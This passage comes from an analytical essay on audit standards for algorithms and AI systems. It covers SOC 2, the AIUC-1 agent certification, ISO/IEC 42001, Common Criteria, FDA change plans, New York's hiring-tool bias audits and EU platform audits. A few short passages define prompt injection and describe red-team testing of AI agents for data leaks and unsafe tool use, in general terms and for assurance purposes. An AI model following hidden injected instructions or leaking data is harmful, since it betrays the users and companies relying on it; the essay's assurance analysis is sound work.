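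The AICPA also revises the criteria from time to time. In October 2026 it opened a consultation on changes (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), with comments open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It has also proposed updates to the separate criteria for how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The description criteria matter because the company writes the description itself and could otherwise leave out whatever it didn't want the accountant to test.

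Since companies differ, their SOC reports should differ too. But software vendors now promise faster and cheaper reports, and accountants quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* worry about the quality of the work. The journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* warns of firms that produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients.

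The most serious allegations concern Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that a group of anonymous former customers examined 494 SOC 2 reports and alleged that 493 were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors. Delve denies fabricating evidence. It says that it supplied standard templates and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Whoever is right, similarity between reports is easy to measure, and anyone who supervises auditors could check for it routinely. Shared grammatical errors would be a stronger sign of copied text than shared controls, which two companies may well have independently.

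SOC 2 does little to address the risks specific to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. One such risk is prompt injection, in which an agent follows an instruction that someone has hidden in a web page or document. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* observes that without a comprehensive framework for AI, the vendor first has to consider its own risks, and its assessment helps determine what the auditor measures. This gives the vendor a good deal of influence over its own audit.

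In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a standard for agents called AIUC-1. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. The company chooses which of its agents to certify.
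2. AIUC compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps it to close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent with hostile scenarios that might produce invented facts, data leaks, harmful answers or unsafe use of tools.
4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, certified companies undergo a yearly review of their controls and quarterly red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave. KPMG lists Cursor and Lovable, which make AI coding tools, among the certified companies.

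On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA's magazine also refers to "SOC 2 plus AIUC-1" in the podcast listing beside *Agentic accounting has arrived*. The combination adds technical tests of what an agent does, repeated quarterly, to the accountant's examination of the company's controls. The certification is still being piloted, with the full launch expected in early 2027 according to Journal of Accountancy, so nobody can yet judge the quality of the audits.

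In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser describes structural weaknesses in AIUC-1. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also picks the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, whose ratings became inflated before the 2008 financial crisis while the companies they rated paid them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. That gives them a real incentive to prevent losses, but only those that the policies cover and that someone successfully claims. It gives less protection to people outside the contract, such as a job applicant whom a customer's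 agent wrongly rejects.

### ISO management standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for how organisations manage matters such as quality or information security. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, does this for AI. Its main clauses require every certified organisation to assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, from which the organisation may choose. It writes a "statement of applicability" that names the controls it needs and gives reasons for including some and excluding others.

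A welfare office that buys its fraud model might exclude several controls on software development because its supplier does that work. It would find it harder to justify excluding an assessment of the effects on claimants. The organisation chooses what to exclude, and an outside certifier sees each exclusion and checks whether the reasons fit the risks. Customers learn less, because organisations seldom publish the statement that records these exclusions, and a certificate may cover only one department.

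A standard for algorithmic audits could use almost the same device, listing the usual tests for a type of system and letting the auditor omit any of them with a published reason. For example, an auditor could have a good reason not to test for differences between ethnic groups if the system only schedules lorry maintenance, but a lack of data would not be a good reason. Readers could tell the good reasons from the bad ones.

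ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation, whereas AIUC-1 covers a particular agent, and Sigman recommends using them together. A company can be well managed on paper and still make a dangerous product. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland assessed the quality management of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, under the EU's rules for medical devices. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the business records or ordered an examination of the implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company had been using industrial silicone. Similarly, an AI auditor who reads a developer's bias policy but never tests the model could miss bias in the model itself.

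### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls, has a fixed catalogue of security requirements and a fixed method for evaluating products against them. To allow for differences between types of product, governments and industry groups use the catalogue to write a "protection profile" for each type. A manufacturer then writes a "security target" to explain how its own product meets the profile. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national authority issues the certificate, which authorities in other member countries recognise within agreed limits.

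Many requirements in the catalogue contain blanks. For example, one requires the product to detect when a number of login attempts have failed and then take an action, with the number and the action left blank. A profile for smart cards might fill in three attempts and a permanent block. A profile for office computers might let the administrator choose a number within a range. The wording of the requirement stays the same, so different evaluators know what to check, but the details suit the product.

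A manufacturer has less freedom under a strict profile than a company has under SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. It can't drop a requirement from the firewall profile just because its firewall would fail it. Some countries also certify products without a profile, which gives manufacturers much of this freedom back. Profiles could also be written for algorithms. A profile for welfare-fraud models could make every office report how many honest claims its model wrongly flags, while a profile for video recommenders could leave out that metric and require tests of what children see. The people who write the profile would then choose the metric. They don't have a particular product to protect, although industry groups that help to write profiles have interests too.

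The best-known complaint about Common Criteria is that evaluation takes too long and concentrates on documents. Microsoft released Windows 2000 in February 2000 but didn't receive the certificate until October 2002. The certificate showed that the product met a profile for well-managed offices without hostile users, which covered only accidental or casual attempts to get around security. Many computers on the internet faced far more serious attacks, and Microsoft kept fixing serious flaws in the certified product. Buyers could easily misread the certificate because it carried assurance level 4 on a scale of 7. The level reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, and even the most thorough examination is of little use if the profile doesn't match the threats the buyer faces.

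The United States later moved from these general levels to profiles that specify the tests for each type of product, at least for most commercial products. This makes results easier to compare. But writing a profile takes time, and developers of AI agents may change what the agents do before the profile is ready.

### Changes to medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for developers who regularly retrain their software, so since December 2022 the law has let makers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without another review.

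The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices fixes what a plan for changing a device contains, while the changes and pass marks vary between devices. In the plan, the maker describes each change, sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a program looks for fractures in X-ray images. Its maker plans to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promises to release a new version only if it finds at least 92% of fractures overall and in every age group. If it finds only 91% among people over 80, the old version stays in use. Teaching the program to look for tumours would change its intended use and so would need a new review, whatever the test results.

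The maker proposes the limits and the FDA agrees to them. The maker then runs the later tests and decides whether its own product has passed, which is an evident weakness, though these plans are too new to have had a notorious failure. Reusing one set of test images makes this worse, because a maker that tries 20 retrained versions on the same images may choose one that scored best by chance. A plan should therefore require fresh test data.

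Small changes can also add up. An older FDA route lets a device onto the market if it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, which may itself have entered the same way. DePuy's ASR XL metal hip came through this route in 2005 without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after a British registry showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. The 2022 law limits this danger for devices with change plans. A maker that compares a new device to one of these has to use the version that the FDA reviewed, not a later, changed one.

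An auditor of algorithms could agree on a similar plan and publish it with the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, in audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, every finding should come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when an important one is no longer met. The plan could include such conditions. For a coding agent, it might allow new wording in the menus, require the auditor's core tests after a change to the agent's instructions, and end the verdict when the vendor replaces the underlying model.

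### Three systems under one method

The table applies these devices to the welfare-fraud model, a service that recommends videos to teenagers, and an agent that writes and runs code. All the details are invented.

| Field | Fixed for every system | Welfare-fraud model | Video recommender | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | State the version, settings, people affected and exclusions | Version 3, the cut-off at 1,000 claims and the suspended payments | Home page and autoplay for users aged 13 to 17 | The agent with its underlying model, tools and permissions |
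| Harm | State who gets hurt and how | Honest claimants go weeks without money | Teenagers see videos that encourage self-harm | Customers lose data |
| Metric | Choose it before testing and give reasons | Ratio between two groups' rates of wrongful flags | Share of sessions in which such a video appears | Share of tasks in which the agent deletes something without permission |
| Threshold | Give a figure and say who set it | At most 1.25, set by the ministry | Below 1%, set by the online safety regulator | Below 0.1%, set in an industry profile |
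| Evidence | The auditor selects the data | A month of claims, investigated without sight of the scores | Sessions on new test accounts, checked against company records | Realistic tasks on a copy of a company's computer system |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Next audit | Give a date and a list of changes that end the verdict | One year, a new version or a new cut-off | One year, or a new goal for the ranking | Three months, a new model or a new tool |

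The confidence level is the only number that is the same for every system. In the other rows, the standard specifies what the auditor has to state, but the answer depends on the system. A ratio between groups makes sense for the welfare office because it is supposed to treat claimants equally. The ratio would be irrelevant for the coding agent, because losing files harms customers even if it happens to all of them equally often.

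None of the three auditees sets its own threshold. A company may know best how its product works, but it also stands to lose if it fails the audit. If no law, regulator or industry profile supplies a figure, the auditor should explain in the report where the figure came from.

### How many trials are enough?

The confidence level can stay fixed while the tolerable failure rate varies, and the amount of testing then follows by arithmetic. Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is

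(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 95% confidence, a system that only just fails the criterion should have at most a 5% chance of passing the audit. If the limit is 1%, the auditor needs the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 trials. Dividing 3 by the tolerable rate gives approximately the same answer, with 300 trials for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

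| Tolerable failure rate | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The recommender in the earlier table would need about 300 sessions and the coding agent about 3,000 tasks. The formula doesn't apply to the welfare model, because its criterion compares two rates. For that model, the auditor uses the same 95% level for the confidence interval around the ratio of those rates.

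Testing for rare failures takes many trials, and requiring no failures at all is strict. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A fairer plan might allow one failure in 473 trials, which gives the same confidence. The auditor has to choose the plan beforehand and count every attempt. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test once, but a 40% chance of passing at least once if its developer may run the test ten times and report only the best result.

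The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If an auditor runs 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent always handles a given task the same way, the auditor has 30 independent trials, not 300. Thirty successes show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

The same arithmetic helps interpret published claims. KPMG said one of its AI agents went through more than 900 technical tests for its AIUC-1 certificate with no critical or major vulnerability, CFO Dive reported. Nine hundred independent samples of ordinary use with no failures would support a failure rate below about 0.33%. But the tests covered several kinds of problem, including invented facts, unsafe content and prompt injection. If there were four kinds with 225 tests each, the upper limit for each kind would be about 1.3%. The agent may also have had failures that didn't count as critical or major vulnerabilities.

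The results of hostile tests need to be interpreted differently because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Security auditors should therefore report how much effort an attack took as well as how often it worked.

### Does harm depend too much on context?

Some people would reject any shared audit method. They could argue that harm depends on circumstances that no such method can anticipate. A payment three weeks late annoys a claimant with savings but may get another claimant evicted. A video about anorexia may help one teenager recover and make another more ill. They could also argue that a shared method will draw auditors towards whatever is easy to count, while good audits need people who know the setting and the individuals in it.

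Older fields provide some evidence for this view. The AICPA has warned about identical SOC 2 engagements, which show what happens when auditors treat a shared method as a template. The Windows 2000 certificate rested on assumptions that didn't hold for many users. Auditors make a related mistake, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", when they draw conclusions about a whole system from one part examined in isolation.

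However, the objection applies mainly to shared thresholds and metrics, and procedure is easier to share. Financial audit standards require evidence for the value of a bank's loans and an opinion in a familiar form, but they don't set the value itself. Brundage and colleagues want the same combination for AI, with a standard process that leaves auditors free to choose their methods and to adjust the scope if they find something unexpected. They would also let auditors define the criteria and metrics, so that companies can't simply have their own choices confirmed.

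Even criteria that differ between systems can be held to a shared test. Lam and colleagues point to ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than financial accounts, under which auditors assess whether criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The welfare office's preferred measure, the share of flags that turn out to be correct, is understandable but incomplete because it ignores the burden on honest claimants. An auditor can establish this without using a threshold from another system. A duty to consult the people affected would also include the claimant who fears eviction.

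The reply works less well for the recommender. The invented criterion assumes that people can agree on which videos encourage self-harm, and that one such video in a session is the right thing to count. If the damage comes from hundreds of individually harmless videos over a year, no single session contains a failure, and the audit would miss the damage whether it ran 300 trials or 3,000. A shared procedure can't supply a valid metric when nobody has one. It can only keep the auditor from pretending to have one, by requiring them to mark that harm "not assessed" and describe whatever other evidence exists, such as interviews with teenagers and their doctors.

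Results would also be harder to compare. If the welfare model and the coding agent both passed, an independent auditor would have followed the same steps for each and reached a conclusion with 95% confidence, but the two systems might not be equally safe. A certificate that shows only a common badge could lead people to think they are, so it would be better to print the harm, the metric and the threshold on the certificate.

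## What happened when a law fixed one test for every hiring tool?

Under SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, the company chooses much of what the auditor will check. New York City, by contrast, has enforced a law since July 2023 that makes every auditor of hiring software calculate the same figure, whether the tool sorts CVs, scores video interviews or ranks employees for promotion. No other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

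### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical techniques to score, classify or recommend job applicants or employees up for promotion. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer therefore needs no audit if it treats the score as one of several equal factors, or if it uses software only to find people it might invite to apply.

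A covered tool needs a bias audit every year. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the city doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. The employer has to publish a summary on its website, including the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose group is unknown.

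At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

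### The impact ratio

The figure that every auditor calculates is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move on to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 200 men and 180 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 men and 36 women for an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. The tool would have had to select 44 women for their ratio to reach 0.8, the level in the four-fifths rule. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for the 14 combinations of these with sex, which makes 23 ratios.

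Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 must publish the figure but may keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though not as proof of illegal discrimination. An employer that publishes a low ratio may therefore be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue it.

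### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool can identify good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large sample, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates.

The ratio also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, which leaves out disability, age and pregnancy. A tool that scores speech in video interviews could mark down most applicants with a stammer and still have a ratio of 1 for every group in the audit. Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the city's draft rules and found that industry lobbying had helped to narrow the law, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The required calculations are a minimum, and an auditor may add others, as Lam and colleagues do in their criterion audits. But nearly every audit that Gerchick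 and colleagues reviewed reported only on the required groups.

Using the median causes another problem for tools that output scores, because few employers interview half of all applicants. In the invented example below, 200 men and 200 women apply, and the employer interviews the 40 highest scorers.

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, as in the city's rules | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 95 of 200 (47.5%) | 0.90 |
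| Top 40 scores, as the employer uses them | 28 of 200 (14%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 0.43 |

The published audit would show a ratio of 0.90, although women are less than half as likely as men to get an interview. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores, in a way that reflects how employers use the tool.

Small groups are hard to measure reliably under any metric. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules allow audits to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids meaningless numbers but can hide the people about whom least is known. Wright and colleagues found that published reports left out a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

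### How many employers published an audit?

Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, but didn't submit applications. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

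The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some employers may not use such tools, and others may use them in ways the law doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have had one. The students would also have missed any notice an employer sent by email. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

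The researchers also surveyed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law did not apply to them. One of the others used such tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reports that some employers turned away from the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. An employer may therefore have no audit because the law led it to avoid the tools, but whether applicants are better off depends on how fairly the human recruiters choose.

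In late 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, a US research organisation, held 15 interviews with 17 practitioners and experts. Groves and colleagues published the detailed results, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) drew policy lessons from the same interviews, so the two publications are not independent evidence. The auditors said they had trouble getting data from companies and lacked clear standards for their own role. Some told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. In their experience, many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8.

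The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a system of independent auditing that made hiring fairer. The interviews and the small number of published audits, about 20 by the institute's count, are good evidence that the auditing system was weak, but they don't show whether hiring became fairer, because nobody has comparable figures on discrimination from before and after the law.

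### What do the published audits show?

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditing firms. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

Wright and colleagues found only 9 of 386 ratios (2.3%) below 0.8, which appears to contradict this result because they counted individual ratios rather than audits with at least one low ratio. If 2.3% of ratios were low and fell at random among audits with 23 ratios each, about 42% of the audits would contain at least one. The later study also covers more tools and a longer period.

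Neither percentage reliably describes the tools that employers use, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down its report before their study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

Even the published ratios are often uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered those with complete information. The city's guidance forbids auditors to infer the missing details, such as from names. In the earlier example, suppose another 60 people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 36 out of 240, or 15%. If they were all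 women and the tool selected them all, the rate would be 96 out of 240, or 40%. The men's rate is 30%, so the auditor couldn't tell which sex the tool favoured.

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed, more realistically, that these people had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the share that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%.

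The city's rules also let employers pool their data. An employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit based on other companies' applicants, and one that has used it may contribute only a small part of the data. Several employers posted audits of the same vendor's tools with apparently identical results. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

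Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and the city sets no requirements for how they produce it. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. One auditor used a random number generator to fill in applicants' scores, and another set of test data produced equal selection rates for every group. An audit based on data like this can meet a requirement to report a ratio without measuring anything about the tool.

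### How did the city enforce the law?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The reviewers interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and re-examined a set of published bias audits. They called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

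Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted its results. The department had not used its own workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office. The law firm DLA Piper advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits, so both firms gain if employers worry about compliance. Their accounts agree on the main numbers, however.

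The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where useful. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. This was a serious omission, because applicants who receive no notice will seldom know they have anything to complain about.

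Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and doesn't require a complaint first, which favours the Comptroller's reading, at least for violations visible on a website.

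The department's leadership changed in 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and analytics. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The changes at the department make stricter enforcement more likely, but the published studies all predate them.

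### Was the metric to blame?

Because the metric is narrow, readers can learn little from a published audit about whether a tool is accurate or treats disabled applicants fairly. But the narrow metric doesn't explain why there are so few audits, since a better one would make no difference to an employer that has decided the law doesn't apply to it.

The metric may have discouraged publication indirectly. Lawyers use the same ratio in discrimination cases, and the law does not protect an employer that publishes a low one. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day, whereas a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. A company's lawyers might therefore think it safer to break the city's law than to publish the results. But any measure that gave clear evidence of discrimination would create this problem, so the ratio's narrowness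 is not the cause.

Employers' discretion is the best-supported explanation for the shortage of audits. Two companies can use the same tool, but only one will need an audit if the other gives the score slightly less weight. Recruiters decide that weight, and applicants and researchers can't see it. The survey fits this explanation, although 26 replies are a small sample and some of the 23 employers that called themselves exempt were surely right. Wright and colleagues would remove most of the discretion by having the law cover any system that assigns applicants a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

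The evidence of weak enforcement is more direct, since two sets of officials examined the same 32 companies and one found far more problems. Weak enforcement helps explain why faulty audits stayed online and why employers could withhold bad results with little risk. But all 32 companies had published something, so the comparison can't show how many others broke the law by publishing nothing.

Discretion and weak enforcement also made each other worse. A company can claim to be exempt without being challenged as long as nobody inspects how its recruiters use the tool. More inspections would expose false claims, but they couldn't force an audit on a company that had lawfully arranged its hiring process to avoid one. A city that wanted more audits would therefore have to change the definition as well as hire inspectors. Changing the metric alone would achieve very little.

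### The case for a fixed test

An auditor can calculate the impact ratio with almost no work, using only the number of applicants and the number of selections in each group. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the auditing company Eticas, describe software that automates the tests the law requires. Collecting good data is harder, as the auditors' complaints about access show, but a more elaborate metric would need at least as much data.

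A fixed formula is also easy to check. Gerchick and colleagues found that some reported selection rates didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. They also found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group. Auditors had interpreted the rule about the comparison group differently, for example by including different groups. So even a simple definition has to be precise. But if every auditor had chosen a different measure, outsiders would have had much more trouble spotting the errors or combining 116 audits in one dataset.

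The formula also stops an employer from switching to a more favorable ratio. In the first example, the employer would get 0.88 by comparing rejections instead of selections. The Ada Lovelace Institute counts the creation of a standard test among the law's successes. Auditors also told its researchers that the law had led some companies to adopt broader responsible AI practices.

A fixed metric doesn't make the whole audit uniform. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York left auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two ratios of 0.85 may look comparable even though one comes from a single employer's real applicants and the other from pooled or artificial data.

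The New York experience supports keeping the ratio as a core test for every tool, but defining the comparison group more clearly and calculating the ratio at each employer's cut-off. Auditors would then add tests for each type of tool. They could check how a video-interview tool scores people with speech impairments, and whether a CV-ranking tool places applicants lower because of a gap in employment due to illness.

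## What happened when the choice of test was left open?

New York's hiring law prescribes one figure and leaves much of the rest of the audit open. The EU's rules for the largest online platforms instead fix the form of the audit report, the level of assurance and the kinds of opinion, but let platforms and auditors decide how to test each legal duty. ASB 018, a US standard for software that interprets DNA evidence, gives forensic laboratories similar freedom. An auditor can follow either the EU rules or ASB 018 without establishing whether the system is good enough.

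### The rules for platform audits

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit of whether they meet their duties under the act. These duties range from answering people who report illegal content to assessing the risks their services create for democracy or public health. The audit also covers any code of conduct that the platform has signed under the act. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months, and can't work for the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Zornetta (2026) points out in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that few firms have both this independence and the expertise the act demands.

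*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which the European Commission adopted in October 2023, sets out the details and supplies templates for the auditor's report and the platform's reply. The Commission requires reasonable assurance, which means the auditor has to be confident enough to state that the platform complied. Under limited assurance, a weaker level, the auditor would only have to state that they had found no evidence that it hadn't.

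Auditors plan their tests around the same three risks as in financial auditing, adapted to legal duties. For example, a platform must tell people who report illegal content what it decided. The inherent risk is that the platform fails to do this because of the nature of the service and how people use it. This risk is high if millions of reports arrive in dozens of languages. The control risk is that the platform's own checks don't catch the missing replies, and the detection risk is that the auditor's tests don't catch them either.

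For each duty, the auditor reaches one of four conclusions: positive, positive with comments (the platform complies but should improve something), negative, or a disclaimer (the auditor lacks the evidence for a conclusion). A single negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative.

The regulation gives auditors much less guidance on what counts as a breach, and leaves them to decide how large an error must be before it is material. Zornetta doubts that anyone can give reasonable assurance on complex technical systems without shared benchmarks. When the Commission consulted on the draft, one respondent asked it to explain what reasonable assurance would require, and another asked for limited assurance instead.

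### Who decides what "frequently" means?

The act tells platforms to handle complaints in a timely way and to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content, without saying how soon or how often. Before the audit starts, the platform sends the auditor the benchmarks it uses for these terms. Facebook counted 72 hours as timely and seven violations within a year as frequent. The penalty for reaching seven was a 24-hour block limited to certain places. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, considers the second benchmark surprisingly lenient but welcomes that outsiders can now read it in the audit report.

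Holznagel found no instance in which Ernst & Young (EY), the accountancy firm that audited Facebook, interpreted a duty for itself or called a definition by Meta, Facebook's owner, inadequate. EY generally copied the text of the act as its audit criterion and added Facebook's own definition where there was one. Its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and the audit report made Meta responsible for "making interpretations, defining ambiguous terms". Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, whom Zornetta quotes, had warned that platforms could supply the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework".

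An audit's result can depend heavily on the benchmark. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 complaints and finds that a platform answered 970 of them within 72 hours but only 400 within 24 hours. The platform met its duty in 97% of cases if the deadline is 72 hours, but in only 40% if it is 24 hours. A larger sample would make both percentages more precise, but it wouldn't help the auditor decide which deadline the act requires. None of the three audit risks covers the possibility that the benchmark is wrong.

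Auditors can also overlook a problem if they never work out what a duty demands. Article 38 of the act requires large platforms to offer an option for recommending content without profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that this option was "non-sticky" on Facebook and Instagram, meaning that users' choices did not last. EY didn't mention the problem. Holznagel attributes this to EY never having set out whether Article 38 requires the choice to be effective.

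Zornetta blames the regulation for this, because it left auditors to establish the standards and let companies set their own benchmarks. Holznagel finds the regulation ambiguous but thinks auditors are at fault. On Holznagel's reading, the platform's benchmarks may help an auditor choose a compatible metric, but the auditor still has to decide what the act requires. FTI Consulting, which audited X, applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions and disclosed the benchmark. This supports Holznagel, since FTI worked under the same regulation as EY, although nothing in the regulation obliged the other firms to do the same.

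The auditors have a reasonable defence. Most of them are accountants, and only courts can settle what a law means. Two firms might read "timely" differently, and one might fail a platform for conduct that the Commission would accept. Holznagel agrees that audits would become more subjective if auditors interpreted the law. He thinks this would be an advantage, because auditors, companies and regulators could compare their interpretations and work towards a consensus. For that to happen, auditors would have to publish their interpretations and the reasons for them.

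### The first two rounds

The first 19 audit reports appeared in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. The dominance of these three accountancy firms fits a warning by Terzis and colleagues earlier in 2024 about the "standardising grip of traditional auditors". The table groups Zornetta's counts of conclusions by firm.

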